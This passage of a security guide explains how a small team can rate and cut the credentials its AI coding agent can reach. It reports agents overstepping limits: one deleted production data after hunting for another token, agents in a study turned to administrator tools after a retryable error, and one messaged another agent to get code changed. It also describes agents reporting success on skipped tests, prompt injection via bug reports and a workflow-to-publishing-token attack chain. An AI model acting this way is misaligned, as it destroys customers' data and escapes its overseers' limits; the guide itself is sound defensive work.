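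She then writes down how the team would undo the action, which can depend on whether someone performs it through the dashboard, the API or the command line. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume through the API. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that only dashboard deletions could be undone within 48 hours. Subham, in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, got the same answer about a project deleted from the command line. A developer who had used only the dashboard would have believed she had two days to undo a deletion, even one her agent made through the API. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to the API, and lists undoable volume deletions among its changes for 1 May.

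Whether a team can recover also depends on what was deleted. After the PocketOS recovery, a customer who had accidentally deleted the tables inside a database asked Railway for the same help. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards had covered deleting a whole volume. So a hosting token and a database login may both be able to delete the same data, but the team may be able to recover it in only one of those cases.

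A backup counts only if it would survive the action and someone has restored from it before. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a July 2026 case in which an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and the backups restored only part of the data. The developer should record where the backup is, how old it could be, and when someone last restored from it. If nobody ever has, she should treat the action as irreversible.

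Pinbrook copies its database to AWS every night. If someone deleted the server's disk in the evening, the team could lose a day of bookings, and some guests would arrive at hotels that weren't expecting them. The hosting token can't be used to delete the backups, because they are stored with a different provider, but the agent can also reach an AWS administrator key that can.

Some actions have no undo at all. A backup restores deleted data, but it does nothing about data that a stranger has copied.

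The last thing to record is how soon anyone would notice the damage. PocketOS found out almost at once, and Crane was writing to Railway within ten minutes. If a similar deletion happened on a Friday evening and nobody looked until Monday morning, a 48-hour undo period would already have ended. Copying is harder to notice than deletion because everything still works afterwards. The owner of a stolen backup may learn of the theft only from the thief or a customer.

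An agent that uses a developer's own login makes this worse, because the service's log will show her name for its actions as well as hers. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) lists four questions that Anthropic's security team asks before approving an agent, one of which is whether the team can tell the agent's actions from the user's. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, also cites a report that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. Most of those organisations are unlike a company of five, but a small team has no reason to assume it would spot misuse of a valid login sooner.

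### Following the chain from one credential to the next

The worst damage a credential could do may not be clear from its permission page, because one credential can often be used to get another. The developer checks whether it gives access to any place where other credentials are stored, such as a server's environment variables or build secrets, and whether it can create new ones. For example, an AWS administrator key can create more keys, which keep working after someone revokes the first.

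Pinbrook's GitHub token shows how much this can change. On a first look, the worst it permits is to copy or delete the company's source code. That would be unpleasant, but every developer has a full copy of the code, and the code contains no guest data. The lead developer rates the token as medium. Then she sees `workflow` among its scopes and follows the chain:

1. The token can change the workflow that builds and publishes Pinbrook's software package.
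2. That workflow receives the publishing token from the build secrets, so an added line could send the publishing token to an outside address.
3. Whoever has the publishing token can release a new version of the package with malicious code in it.
4. The production server installs the newest version each time it restarts, and the malicious code then runs with access to the guest database.

The details of Pinbrook's build are invented, but the second step follows from how GitHub works. According to GitHub's *Encrypted secrets*, anyone who can edit a workflow file can use and read the secrets in it. GitHub hides secret values in a job's log, but this doesn't stop a changed job from sending them somewhere else. The attackers who stole the Nx publishing token in 2025 also got it by making a build workflow run their own script.

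A token without the `workflow` scope may still let its holder run code in build jobs. These jobs usually run scripts from the repository, such as its tests, and anyone who can change the repository's code can change those scripts.

The team's own settings determine whether the chain works. GitHub (2021) describes keeping a secret at the level of the whole organisation, one repository, or one environment within a repository, such as production. According to GitHub's current documentation, if an environment requires approval, a job can't read its secrets until a named person agrees. That would stop the chain at the second step if the approver looked at what had changed. Pinbrook keeps its publishing token at repository level, where no approval is needed, so its GitHub token's rating goes up to high.

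The developer can stop following a chain as soon as it reaches customers' data, real money or the live service, because the rating can't go any higher. A chain can also end quickly, as with Pinbrook's Slack token, which can read three staff channels. The lead developer searches them for pasted passwords and finds only one, which the team changed last year, so the token currently gives no access beyond those channels. If a colleague pastes a working production password there tomorrow, the rating will be too low.

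### Permissions that are harmless until they combine

Two permissions can each look safe and still be dangerous together. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to security incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents. If the logs had contained customers' details and the Slack channel had been open to outsiders, the agent could have published those details using only the permissions it had. Anthropic had checked that the logs held no personal data and that the channel was restricted, so the worst outcome its security team could come up with was that people already handling the incident would see some mildly sensitive log lines.

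In November 2025 Anthropic moved the same agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident after the change, the agent found the cause before any person had arrived. It could not write code, so it sent a Slack message to another agent that could, asking for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and no harm followed. Permission to post in Slack had, in effect, always included permission to request code changes, but nobody knew until a more capable model tried it.

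Parisel (2026) formalises this problem in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*. In the theory, one agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Messages count in both directions because a reply can carry instructions as easily as a request can. The organisation picks a threshold for which of these links matter. An agent's "effective autonomy" is then all the actions available to it and to any agent it can influence, directly or through others.

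In one of Parisel's invented examples, an agent requests access to a restricted file and a second agent decides whether to release it. The first agent can't approve its own request, but it can steer the decision because it writes the evidence that the second agent reads. Someone reviewing each agent's permissions separately would find nothing wrong. The theory deliberately assumes the worst, since an agent that can influence another may never do so, and Parisel does not measure how often such combinations cause harm in practice.

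A small team can use the idea without the mathematics. If it runs several agents, it should note which ones can write to a branch, ticket or channel that another reads, and rate the credentials of each agent in such a pair as though it also held the other's.

For a single agent, the team can check credentials in pairs. Pinbrook's 12 credentials make 66 pairs, but the team can skip any pair that includes a credential already rated high, because high is the top rating. Only four credentials are rated lower, which leaves six pairs. The lead developer checks whether the two credentials in each pair could together reach customers, real money or the live service. None of the pairs can, but if one could, she would raise both credentials to high.

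### High, medium and low

The rating depends on the worst action the developer has found, including anything at the end of a chain.

| Rating | Weight | Test |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | It could expose customers' data, move real money, or damage the live service in a way that the team has not shown it can fully reverse within a working day |
| Medium | 2 | It could cost a limited sum, or expose or damage the company's internal material, and the team can state the limit or the repair |
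| Low | 1 | It could affect only test data, or something the team can recreate within an hour |

The developer first checks whether the credential meets the test for high, and considers lower ratings only if it doesn't. Damage counts as reversible only if the team would notice it while it could still be undone. A credential with unknown permissions is rated high until someone finds out what they are.

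The tests rate a credential by the damage it could do, so two credentials of the same kind can have different ratings. Pinbrook's staging database is built like the live one but contains invented guests, so its login is rated low. Many companies copy real customer records into their staging database, and there the same kind of login would be rated high.

### Likelihood scores and money estimates

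In many risk registers, someone rates each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and sorts the list by the result. A team of five has nothing to base the likelihood on, so this finer scale only looks more exact than three ratings.

Suppose Pinbrook scored its hosting token 2 for likelihood, because nobody had used it for eight months, and 5 for impact, for a product of 10. The Slack token, which the agent uses every day, might score 4 and 3, for a product of 12, so Pinbrook would deal with it first. If a colleague thought the hosting token's likelihood should be 3, its product would rise to 15 and the order would reverse. Nobody could say who was right, yet the choice would decide whether a token that can delete the production server came first. Multiplying also assumes that a likelihood of 4 is twice a likelihood of 2, which nobody has measured. Before 24 April, PocketOS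 would probably have given its domain token the lowest likelihood on the scale.

Parisel's formula calculates the distance between two actions, but as Parisel points out, this distance doesn't measure damage. The formula multiplies how far apart the actions' resources are in the organisation's structure by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Two actions on the same resource are therefore at distance zero, even if one reads a database and the other deletes it. The results can be as precise as 0.21875, a value from the worked example, but the organisation still has to choose the sensitivity labels and the threshold.

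Clinton uses "scope X severity" as a quick calculation of the harm an agent could do, rating each in words. Scope could be one file or the whole organisation, and severity could be an anomaly, an annoyance, a data exposure or a true incident. A small team can judge both from the permission pages, without forecasting anything.

An estimate in money is useful where a credential has a real spending limit or balance behind it. Pinbrook's model provider stops accepting requests once the month's bill reaches €400, so a misused key could cost at most €400 a month. Without that limit, the key could run up a bill that the company couldn't pay, and it would no longer be rated medium. The live payment key can refund past bookings out of a balance that is usually around €15,000. These figures are invented, but a real team could find its own in a few minutes. They would help the team decide whether a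 fix is worth an afternoon's work, and they sometimes show that a limit should be lowered.

Other credentials have no such figure. Pinbrook can't know what it would cost if a stranger copied its guests' names and travel dates, because that depends on how many hotels would leave and what a regulator would do. The lead developer leaves the estimate blank for those credentials, because people would be tempted to compare a made-up sum with the €400, which is a real limit.

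### Pinbrook's ratings

The table gives the rating for each credential on Pinbrook's list. As before, the company and its details are invented.

| | Credential | Worst thing it permits | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model-provider key | Run up charges to the monthly limit | Medium | 2 |
| 2 | GitHub token | Take the publishing token through a build workflow and reach production | High | 3 |
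| 3 | SSH key to the production server | Copy or delete everything on the server | High | 3 |
| 4 | AWS administrator key | Delete every backup and create new keys | High | 3 |
| 5 | Production database login | Copy or delete every guest's booking | High | 3 |
| 6 | Staging database login | Delete invented bookings | Low | 1 |
| 7 | Hosting token | Delete the production server's disk | High | 3 |
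| 8 | Package-publishing token | Release malicious code that production installs | High | 3 |
| 9 | Live payment key | Refund real payments | High | 3 |
| 10 | Test payment key | Create payments that involve no money | Low | 1 |
| 11 | Slack token | Read staff messages and post false ones | Medium | 2 |
| 12 | Old AWS key | Copy the customer backups | High | 3 |

Eight credentials are high, two are medium and two are low, so the total is 24 + 4 + 2 = 30.

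The weights are as arbitrary as the scores in a risk register. Three low-rated credentials together are not as dangerous as one high-rated one, and several of the high-rated ones lead to the same guest data, so the total counts some of the damage more than once. Nor can the total be used to compare Pinbrook with another company, which might have split its list differently. It is useful only for comparing the list before and after the team removes access, using the same tests and weights.

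The individual ratings matter more than their total. Before she looked anything up, the lead developer would have named the production database, the server and the AWS administrator key as her dangerous credentials, but not the hosting token in an old script or a key that a colleague deleted from the code long ago.

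## Deciding which credentials a task needs

An agent may need a credential that has a high damage rating. For example, an agent that deploys a new version of a website has to reach the production server, and anyone who can do that can usually also destroy the site. So the team can't decide from the rating alone and has to compare each credential with the agent's work. But an agent chooses its own steps and may choose different ones if it gets the same task twice, so nobody can list exactly what it will need in advance.

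The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The question appears in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February that was open for comment until 2 April. NIST plans to produce a practice guide for enterprises, but the paper doesn't answer the question.

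Christodorescu and colleagues add that an agent has no developer who writes its access rules, only a user who types a request and may know little about security. Agent providers advise users to switch on tools only as needed, but the user must still work out what is needed. She can do this from the task description, from the logs of earlier tasks, or by starting the agent with nothing and adding whatever turns out to be missing.

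### Deriving the needs from the task description

A developer can usually read the task description before the agent reads anything that might contain a stranger's instructions. For "fix the failing payment test and open a pull request", she can list the credentials the task needs in a minute or two.

People leave details out of their requests, so "Sort out the payment problem" might call for the test payment key, the live one or neither. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which leading language models withheld access that a task needed and also granted access it didn't need. In a test of ten such models, the models made more errors when requests were incomplete or the task was loosely defined.

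Even a clearly described task can have several smallest sufficient sets of permissions, each allowing different operations. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. It reports this result for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to data such as mail and files, and for 3.2% on Google's services. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. A small team can then pick the one with the lowest damage rating. For example, Pinbrook's agent could use either the staging database or a customer backup to find out how the software stores a booking, but only the backup contains real guests' data.

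Noyan tested how well a program can work out which permissions a task needs from its description. The test used 600 invented tasks and 15 permissions, such as reading the database or emailing outsiders. Each task had a label listing the fewest permissions needed to complete it. Noyan trained a fairly small language model, the task classifier, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

Noyan measured exposure in points. Four permissions had a risk weight of 3, eight had 2 and three had 1, so an agent with all of them had an exposure of 12 + 16 + 3 = 31 points on every task. Department limits removed an average of 8.65 points (27.9%), and the limits and the classifier together removed 26.15 points (84.4%).

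This metric counts every permission removed as a success, even one the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. For example, the classifier scored 84.2% without the department limits, and the limits added the last 0.2 points by removing one needed permission from each of two tasks.

The exposure figure therefore means little without the share of tasks that lost something they needed. That share was 21% for the classifier alone and 23% for the classifier combined with department limits. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that real use would require a share below 10% and a minimum level of precision, and no setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples instead of training, lowered the share to 11%. But it granted an unneeded permission in 42% of tasks, nearly twice as often as the trained model.

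The results come from one independent researcher's preprint on synthetic data, and Noyan tested the model on the same six departments it had learned from. Nobody tested whether it could be tricked. Noyan accepts that the classifier would grant too much access if an attacker had tampered with the task description. A small team faces that danger when it gives its agent a public bug report as the task, because a stranger wrote the description.

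A quarter of the excess grants involved a single permission, reading the database. Noyan attributes this to the permission covering both harmless and sensitive data. Splitting it would allow a finer decision, even without a classifier. Pinbrook already has separate logins for its staging and production databases, so it can give the agent one without the other.

### Reading the needs off usage logs

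A log records what an agent did on real tasks, so a team can use it to find needs that nobody thought to write down. But the agent may have used a credential that the task didn't need.

*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated operations assistant with 47 tools that had to find a failed release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. In 31% of runs with every tool available, the agent used the terminal to search the logs, so a method based on frequency of use classed the terminal as necessary. When the researchers removed the terminal, the agent read copies of the logs in cloud storage instead, and its success rate stayed about the same. Removing the tool for reading cloud storage cut the success rate from 93% to 5%.

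Relying on logs can also lead a team to remove too much. Luo and colleagues tried two established methods that group permissions into roles based on records of past use. Agents completed 64% and 68% of their tasks with these roles, compared with 79% when they had every tool. The methods dropped tools that tasks needed only occasionally, but kept many high-risk tools because agents used them often.

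A credential that appears often in the log may still be unnecessary. Pinbrook's agent uses its Slack token every day to announce that it has finished a task, but GitHub already notifies the team about each new pull request, and no bug fix depends on the Slack message.

Past use of a credential may not have been legitimate. *Pincer* (2026) describes a system that records which files an agent opened for each request and uses those records to judge later requests. It treats the records as untrusted unless the user approved each access, because an attacker could exploit them. If an agent followed an injected instruction last month, its log includes access that served the attacker as well as access its tasks needed. A log of the PocketOS incident would show the agent using a domain token during a staging task, but that is no reason to let it keep the token.

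Logs are more useful for reviewing a decision than for making the first one. Parkinson and colleagues propose a regular audit to flag permissions for addition if the agent had to borrow them in a large share of recent tasks, and for removal if they have gone unused. The owner decides each time, because frequent use is evidence of need but doesn't show that permanent access is safe.

### Starting with nothing and adding what fails

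The most direct way to find out whether a task needs a credential is to try the task without it. Luo and colleagues define a tool's necessity as the chance of completing the task with the tool minus the chance without it. They ran 512 such trials on each of three public benchmarks and trained a program on the results to predict the outcome for combinations they had not tried. They compared its accuracy with that of other methods.

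| How to judge whether a tool is needed | Accuracy with one or two tools removed | Accuracy with most tools removed |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often agents used it | 66.8% | 55.4% |
| Ask a language model | 72.1% | 64.9% |
| Learn from trials without it | 88.7% | 81.4% |

The right-hand column matters more here because a team that applies least privilege will remove most of its agent's access. The comparison somewhat favours trials, because the researchers also used trials to establish the correct answers. The agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in simulated environments. The study also concerns tools rather than credentials, and one credential can serve many tools.

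A team of five won't run 512 trials, but it can repeat a few tasks its agent has already completed, using a copy of the project and withholding one credential, to see whether the results are still good. A person has to check the results, because an agent that can't run a test may skip it and report success.

An agent that starts with no credentials will interrupt the developer often at first. If the developer grants every request and never revokes any access, the agent will end up with broad access again. Parkinson and colleagues suggest lending access instead. In their example, an agent fixing a failed build first borrows permission to read the code. Six minutes later, after finding the fault, it requests permission to write, and it returns both permissions after another six minutes. They have not yet tested the idea with real agents.

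A missing credential can also lead an agent to look for another one, which is more serious than an interruption. The PocketOS agent looked for another token after encountering a credential mismatch. Research suggests that failures often lead agents to choose tools with greater access.

### What agents do when the weaker tool fails

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports the test of 11 agents that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios contained a task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with higher ones. Any one of the six could complete the task by itself, so an agent never needed the higher privileges. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool was sufficient.

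The first call to each weaker tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would have worked. The stronger tools worked on the first call. The agent had up to five turns. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool while it still had a weaker one left to try.

In one scenario, a user asked an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returned a message that the service was temporarily unavailable, with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying or using its two other ordinary tools, the agent turned to an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through without the usual checks.

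Six agents did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Even these better agents were more likely to choose a stronger tool after failures. GPT-5.2 chose one as its first step in only 5 scenarios, but did so in another 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 more after trying two.

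These rates are probably higher than a team would see in normal work, where the first attempt usually succeeds. Newer models may also behave differently. The pattern is still a warning for any team that starts its agent with little access, because the agent treats every refusal as a failure to work around.

The researchers then tried to change the behaviour of three small Qwen models. They instructed the models to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before going higher. The instructions reduced the use of stronger tools, but the effect weakened once the weaker tools had failed. Training the models specifically to prefer lower privileges worked better and lowered the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27%. The other two models ended at 40% and 19%.

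General safety training didn't have the same effect. Yang and colleagues applied an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. An agent that reliably refuses harmful requests can therefore still use an administrator's tool when a connection drops.

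A written rule such as "never use the production login" is weakest when something has just gone wrong, which is when the team most needs protection. The rule is worth having because it is easy to write and helps somewhat, but it can't replace removing the login. For the same reason, starting an agent with little access is safe only if it can't reach the stronger credentials. If they are still on the laptop, the agent has a reason to look for them each time it is refused access.

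### One agent, one kind of task or a single task

The team also has to choose whether to make this decision once for the agent, once for each kind of task, or separately for every task.

Deciding once for the whole agent takes the least work, but the agent then needs every credential any of its tasks might need. If it deploys the website once a week, it also has access to the production server on the days it only fixes spelling mistakes. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes the same problem with an email agent. The agent doesn't need to send, forward or delete anything to summarise a message. If it can do these things while it reads an attacker's email, the only protection left is the model refusing the attacker's instructions.

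Researchers mostly favour choosing credentials separately for each task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting identity for the agent. *Lingering Authority* (2026) goes further and treats access as out of date once the step that justified it ends. In its example, a coding agent starts in one file and needs a second file for only part of the task, so it should lose access to the second file when that part ends.

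A team of five can't maintain this precision by hand. A classifier like Noyan's could choose the credentials automatically. Training Noyan's took only about 14 minutes on one graphics processor but required 500 labelled examples, which a small team doesn't have. Even with those examples, the classifier would block about a fifth of the team's tasks.

Choosing credentials once for each kind of task gives up some precision but keeps most of the benefit. Luo and colleagues grouped 325 benchmark tasks into roles, adding roles until another brought little improvement. They ended with an average of 6.7 roles, each with about 10 tools, compared with about 46 for an agent with full access. Agents completed 78.2% of the tasks with these roles and 79.4% with full access. The share of tested prompt injections that led to at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%. The remaining cases were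 mostly tasks that needed permission to write.

A task profile lists the credentials that one kind of task may use. Two to four fixed profiles are a sensible choice for a small team, because the whole team can read and debate so few, and someone can set them up once and reuse them. Pinbrook, the invented company, chooses three.

| Profile | Typical task | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Fix a bug or a test and open a pull request | Model-provider key, GitHub access to one repository without workflow rights, test payment key |
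| Data | Check a report or a query against invented bookings | Model-provider key, staging database login |
| Deployment | Release a version that a person has approved | Model-provider key, SSH key to the production server |

Every profile includes the model-provider key because the agent can't run without it. The code profile is the default because it covers most of the work. The deployment profile contains a credential that could be used to destroy the live service, so the lead developer uses that profile only for a release. During that session, the lead developer stays to watch and doesn't give the agent bug reports or web pages to read.

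When the team is unsure whether a credential belongs in a profile, it can decide by the damage rating. Noyan's classifier required higher confidence to grant a high-risk permission than a low-risk one, because an attacker can use an excess permission, while a missing one only delays the task. Pinbrook applies the same reasoning without the statistics. It includes the test payment key in the code profile even though many coding tasks don't touch payments, but it adds a credential with a high damage rating only if the profile's tasks can't be done without it.

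A person should choose the profile before the agent starts, and the agent should have no way to change it. Some tasks fit two profiles. In Luo and colleagues' system, if the program that assigns roles cannot clearly match a session to one of two roles, the agent gets only the tools that both roles include, and the user has to approve the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions. Pinbrook can do the same by hand, or split the task in two, in which case the second part should begin in a new session. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent retains what it has read after losing access to the source. Without a new session, an instruction hidden in a bug report could still be present when the agent receives the production key.

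### What it costs to refuse too much

A profile that is too narrow stops legitimate work. Iyer and Babu measure this with an "over-block rate", the share of tasks requiring authorisation that fail because the agent never got a tool it legitimately needed. Without such a measure, a team could count a very short list of credentials as a success even if its agent finished hardly any tasks.

Suppose Pinbrook gives its agent 40 tasks a week, and 21% of them stop for lack of a permission, as in Noyan's test. That is 8.4 stops a week. If the lead developer spends five minutes on each, she loses 42 minutes a week, or about 36 hours a year. At Noyan's limit of 10%, there would be 4 stops and she would lose 20 minutes a week.

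The number of tasks and the five minutes are invented. Noyan's rate comes from a program that made a new decision for every task, so fixed profiles could do better or worse. A team can find its own rate by recording each time the agent stops over two weeks, along with the task and the missing credential.

Five minutes is also too low an estimate for some stops. If the agent works overnight and stops at eleven in the evening, the team loses the whole night's work. Greater harm may come later, if the developer gets so annoyed that she gives the agent her own login again and leaves it there. A slightly generous profile that people keep using protects the company better than a strict one they abandon after a month.

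If the notes on stops show that the same low- or medium-rated credential is repeatedly missing, the team should add it to the profile. If a missing credential is rated high, the developer can do the step that needs it herself. For a step that comes up twice a month, this takes less time than working out how to let the agent do it safely.

### Pinbrook's payment test

One of the tests for Pinbrook's payment code has started to fail. The lead developer wants the agent to fix it and open a pull request so a colleague can review the change. Before she starts, she asks what each step needs.

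1. To run at all, the agent needs the model-provider key.
2. To read the code and edit it, the agent needs no credential, because the project is already on the laptop.
3. To run the test, the agent needs the test payment key. The test sends a pretend payment to the payment provider, and the database it uses is a temporary one on the laptop with no password.
4. To upload the change and open the pull request, the agent needs GitHub access to this one repository. It doesn't need permission to change build workflows.

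These are exactly the credentials in the code profile. The agent's current GitHub token covers every repository and includes workflow rights, so Pinbrook must replace it with a narrower one. The task does not need nine of the 12 credentials on Pinbrook's list, and those nine account for 24 of the 30 points in Pinbrook's damage ratings.

She considers the live payment key for longest, because the test is about payments. The agent does not need the key, since its job is to make the test pass and the test uses pretend money. A developer in a hurry might include it in case the fault appears only with real cards, but she would want to investigate a fault like that herself.

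The list could still be too short. The test might be failing because the build workflow installs an old version of a library, and the code profile doesn't let the agent change the workflow file. The agent would then have to report the cause and stop, one of the week's eight or so stops, and the lead developer would edit the workflow herself.

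## Removing, narrowing or replacing the access

Pinbrook's coding agent needs three of its 12 credentials to fix the payment test. The lead developer could delete the other nine from her laptop in a few minutes, but other copies of most of them would still work.

### Hiding, deleting and revoking

A team can hide a credential from the agent, delete a copy of it, or revoke it, and people often confuse the three. Suppose the lead developer adds a rule to the agent's settings that stops the agent from opening the old script that contains the hosting token. This hides the token, but the token is still on the laptop, and the agent may find another way to read it. If she deletes the script, a copy of the token in the laptop's backup still works. If she revokes the token, the hosting provider rejects every copy.

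She needs the SSH key to repair the production server, so she can move it where the agent can't reach it instead of revoking it. Moving a credential is enough if someone needs it and no outsider has seen it. If an outsider may have seen it, only revoking it will end that person's access. She should also revoke any key in a private repository's history, because the attackers in the Nx case made thousands of private repositories public.

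Developers who clean up after a leak often delete the secret without revoking it. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* traced more than 22,000 working secrets through the history of repositories on the code-hosting services GitLab and Bitbucket. Where developers had tried to fix the leak, the vast majority had overwritten the file, deleted the repository or rewritten its history, none of which disables a credential. The study can't show how common this mistake is, because it covered only secrets that still worked and so left out developers who had revoked theirs.

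Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% of 10,616 leaked AWS keys still worked when retested in August 2026, and that the median working key was five years old. Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*, adds that 43% of the leaked secrets appeared more than once across repositories, datasets and container images. An owner who deletes her own copy of a key cannot delete copies in other people's datasets.

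### How fast an attacker can use a leaked key

Microsoft's report *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, the framework that GitGuardian used in its test, to search GitHub for application secrets, which programs use to log in to other services. The attackers' agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the affected organisations.

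According to a GitGuardian article on Help Net Security, an AI agent went from searching public code to taking an organisation's data in five minutes. The agent found an application's secret, signed in to the organisation's Microsoft cloud as that application, and began copying data from Azure Key Vault, a service that stores keys and passwords. Some of its requests failed, but it corrected them without a person's help and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

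The five-minute figure comes from one case and is not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out. It is counted from the start of the search, so it doesn't show how soon attackers find a newly leaked key. The key in this case may have been public for years. Accounts differ on the tool used. Help Net Security treats the case as part of the ARTEX campaign, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general.

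*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the attackers signed in with application credentials that were still valid. If the owners had revoked them, the sign-ins would have failed.

A small team can't expect to catch such an attack in progress. ARTEX does not conceal its activity, and its bursts of rapid requests stand out in logs, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). That helps a company with someone watching the logs, but at Pinbrook nobody would look until the next morning.

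The team also cannot rely on the service that issued the key to solve the problem. AWS automatically restricts keys it detects as leaked, but the restriction still permits many damaging actions, according to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*. If a policy called `AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantine` appears on a user's permissions page, AWS has found that user's key in public, and the owner should revoke the key at once.

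### The order of work

The team can deal with its list in this order:

1. Revoke the credentials that nobody uses.
2. Give the agent its own accounts instead of the developer's.
3. Replace broad credentials with narrow ones.
4. Move the rest out of the agent's environment.
5. Make what remains short-lived.

Revoking comes first because an unused credential needs no replacement, and revoking it leaves fewer credentials to narrow, move or renew. Kjoelen's *Forty-four hours* (2026) describes a serious intrusion that the security company Barracuda could have avoided this way. Barracuda had given an outside vendor a cloud access key for a project and didn't revoke it when the work was finished. In October 2026 an attacker broke into the vendor's development environment and apparently found the key there.

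The attacker first used the key on 1 November and reached about 10 of Barracuda's cloud accounts in roughly 44 hours. Each secret gave access to the next system, taking the attacker from the cloud accounts to a data analytics system, then to a token for the source code, and from there to the clusters that ran the company's containers. Nobody at Barracuda needed the key after the project ended, so the company could have revoked it then without disrupting any work.

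Pinbrook's lead developer first revokes the hosting token and the old AWS key from the Git history, because the providers' pages show no recent use of either. She also revokes the Slack token, because no task depends on the agent's messages.

If an issuer's page shows that a key was used recently and nobody on the team can explain why, a forgotten program or a thief may be using it. The developer should check the issuer's log for the address the requests came from. If she still can't explain them, she should revoke the key and accept that something may break.

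### An account for the agent

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out letting an agent use a developer's login and would give every agent its own identity. If the agent works for one person, each request would also carry that person's identity, and the agent could do only what both it and that person are permitted to do.

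Most teams of five don't have a system that can check two identities on each request, but they can still create a separate account for the agent at each service it needs and give it less access than any developer has. Pinbrook opens a GitHub account for its agent and adds that account to the main repository only. The agent's pull requests now appear under its own name. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so the separate account also lets the lead developer approve the agent's work herself.

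Thakker would also separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. An agent that manages servers could write a change and test what it would do, but a person would review the change before it took effect. Pinbrook uses a GitHub rule that prevents anyone from merging code into the main branch without another person's approval.

### Narrow credentials, service by service

GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens as a narrower alternative to its classic tokens. The user can set each of more than 50 permissions to no access, read, or read and write, so a token could grant read access to a project's issues but not its code.

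According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a fine-grained token covers the resources of only one user or organisation, and its creator can limit it further to chosen repositories. These tokens don't yet support everything that classic tokens do, so a developer should try the new token on a real task before revoking the old one.

The table gives a typical narrow credential for each of the other kinds of service, and the worst damage it may still allow.

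| Service | Narrow credential | What it may still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Code hosting (GitHub) | Fine-grained token for one repository, with an expiry date | Changing any ordinary file there, if it can write |
| Cloud (AWS) | Temporary credential for a role limited to named actions and resources | Everything the role permits, until it expires |
| Database (PostgreSQL) | Login that can only read named tables | Copying everything in those tables |
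| Package registry (npm) | Token for one package, or "trusted publishing", in which npm accepts releases from a named build workflow without a stored token | Releasing a malicious version of that package |
| Payments (Stripe) | Restricted key with separate settings for each type of record, or a test key | Reading or changing every record of a permitted type |
| Hosting (Railway) | Project token for one environment | Possibly deleting that environment's data |
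| Model provider | Key for one project, with a spending limit | Spending up to the limit |
| Tool server | Narrow credential held by the server, with its writing tools switched off | Anything the credential permits, if the agent can read it |

The GitHub row follows GitHub's documentation, and the Railway row follows the documentation discussed in connection with PocketOS. The other rows are a starting point based on general practice and have not been checked against each provider's current documentation. Providers rename these features, change their limits and reserve some for paid plans, so the developer should read the provider's documentation before creating anything.

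Some services can also restrict where a credential works or how often it can be used. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes a case from the web-services company Cloudflare. Attackers had a token for a whole account, with no limit on the addresses it worked from or the number of requests. Within an hour, investigators saw about 400 requests to copy databases, although Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded. If only a server with a fixed address needs a token, restricting the token to that address makes a stolen copy much less useful.

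For services that charge by use, a spending limit, or at least an alert, is worth the few minutes it takes to set up. Muncaster reports that only 9.5% of the leaked AWS keys Truffle Security examined had a budget alert. An alert doesn't stop the spending, so it doesn't justify lowering a key's damage rating.

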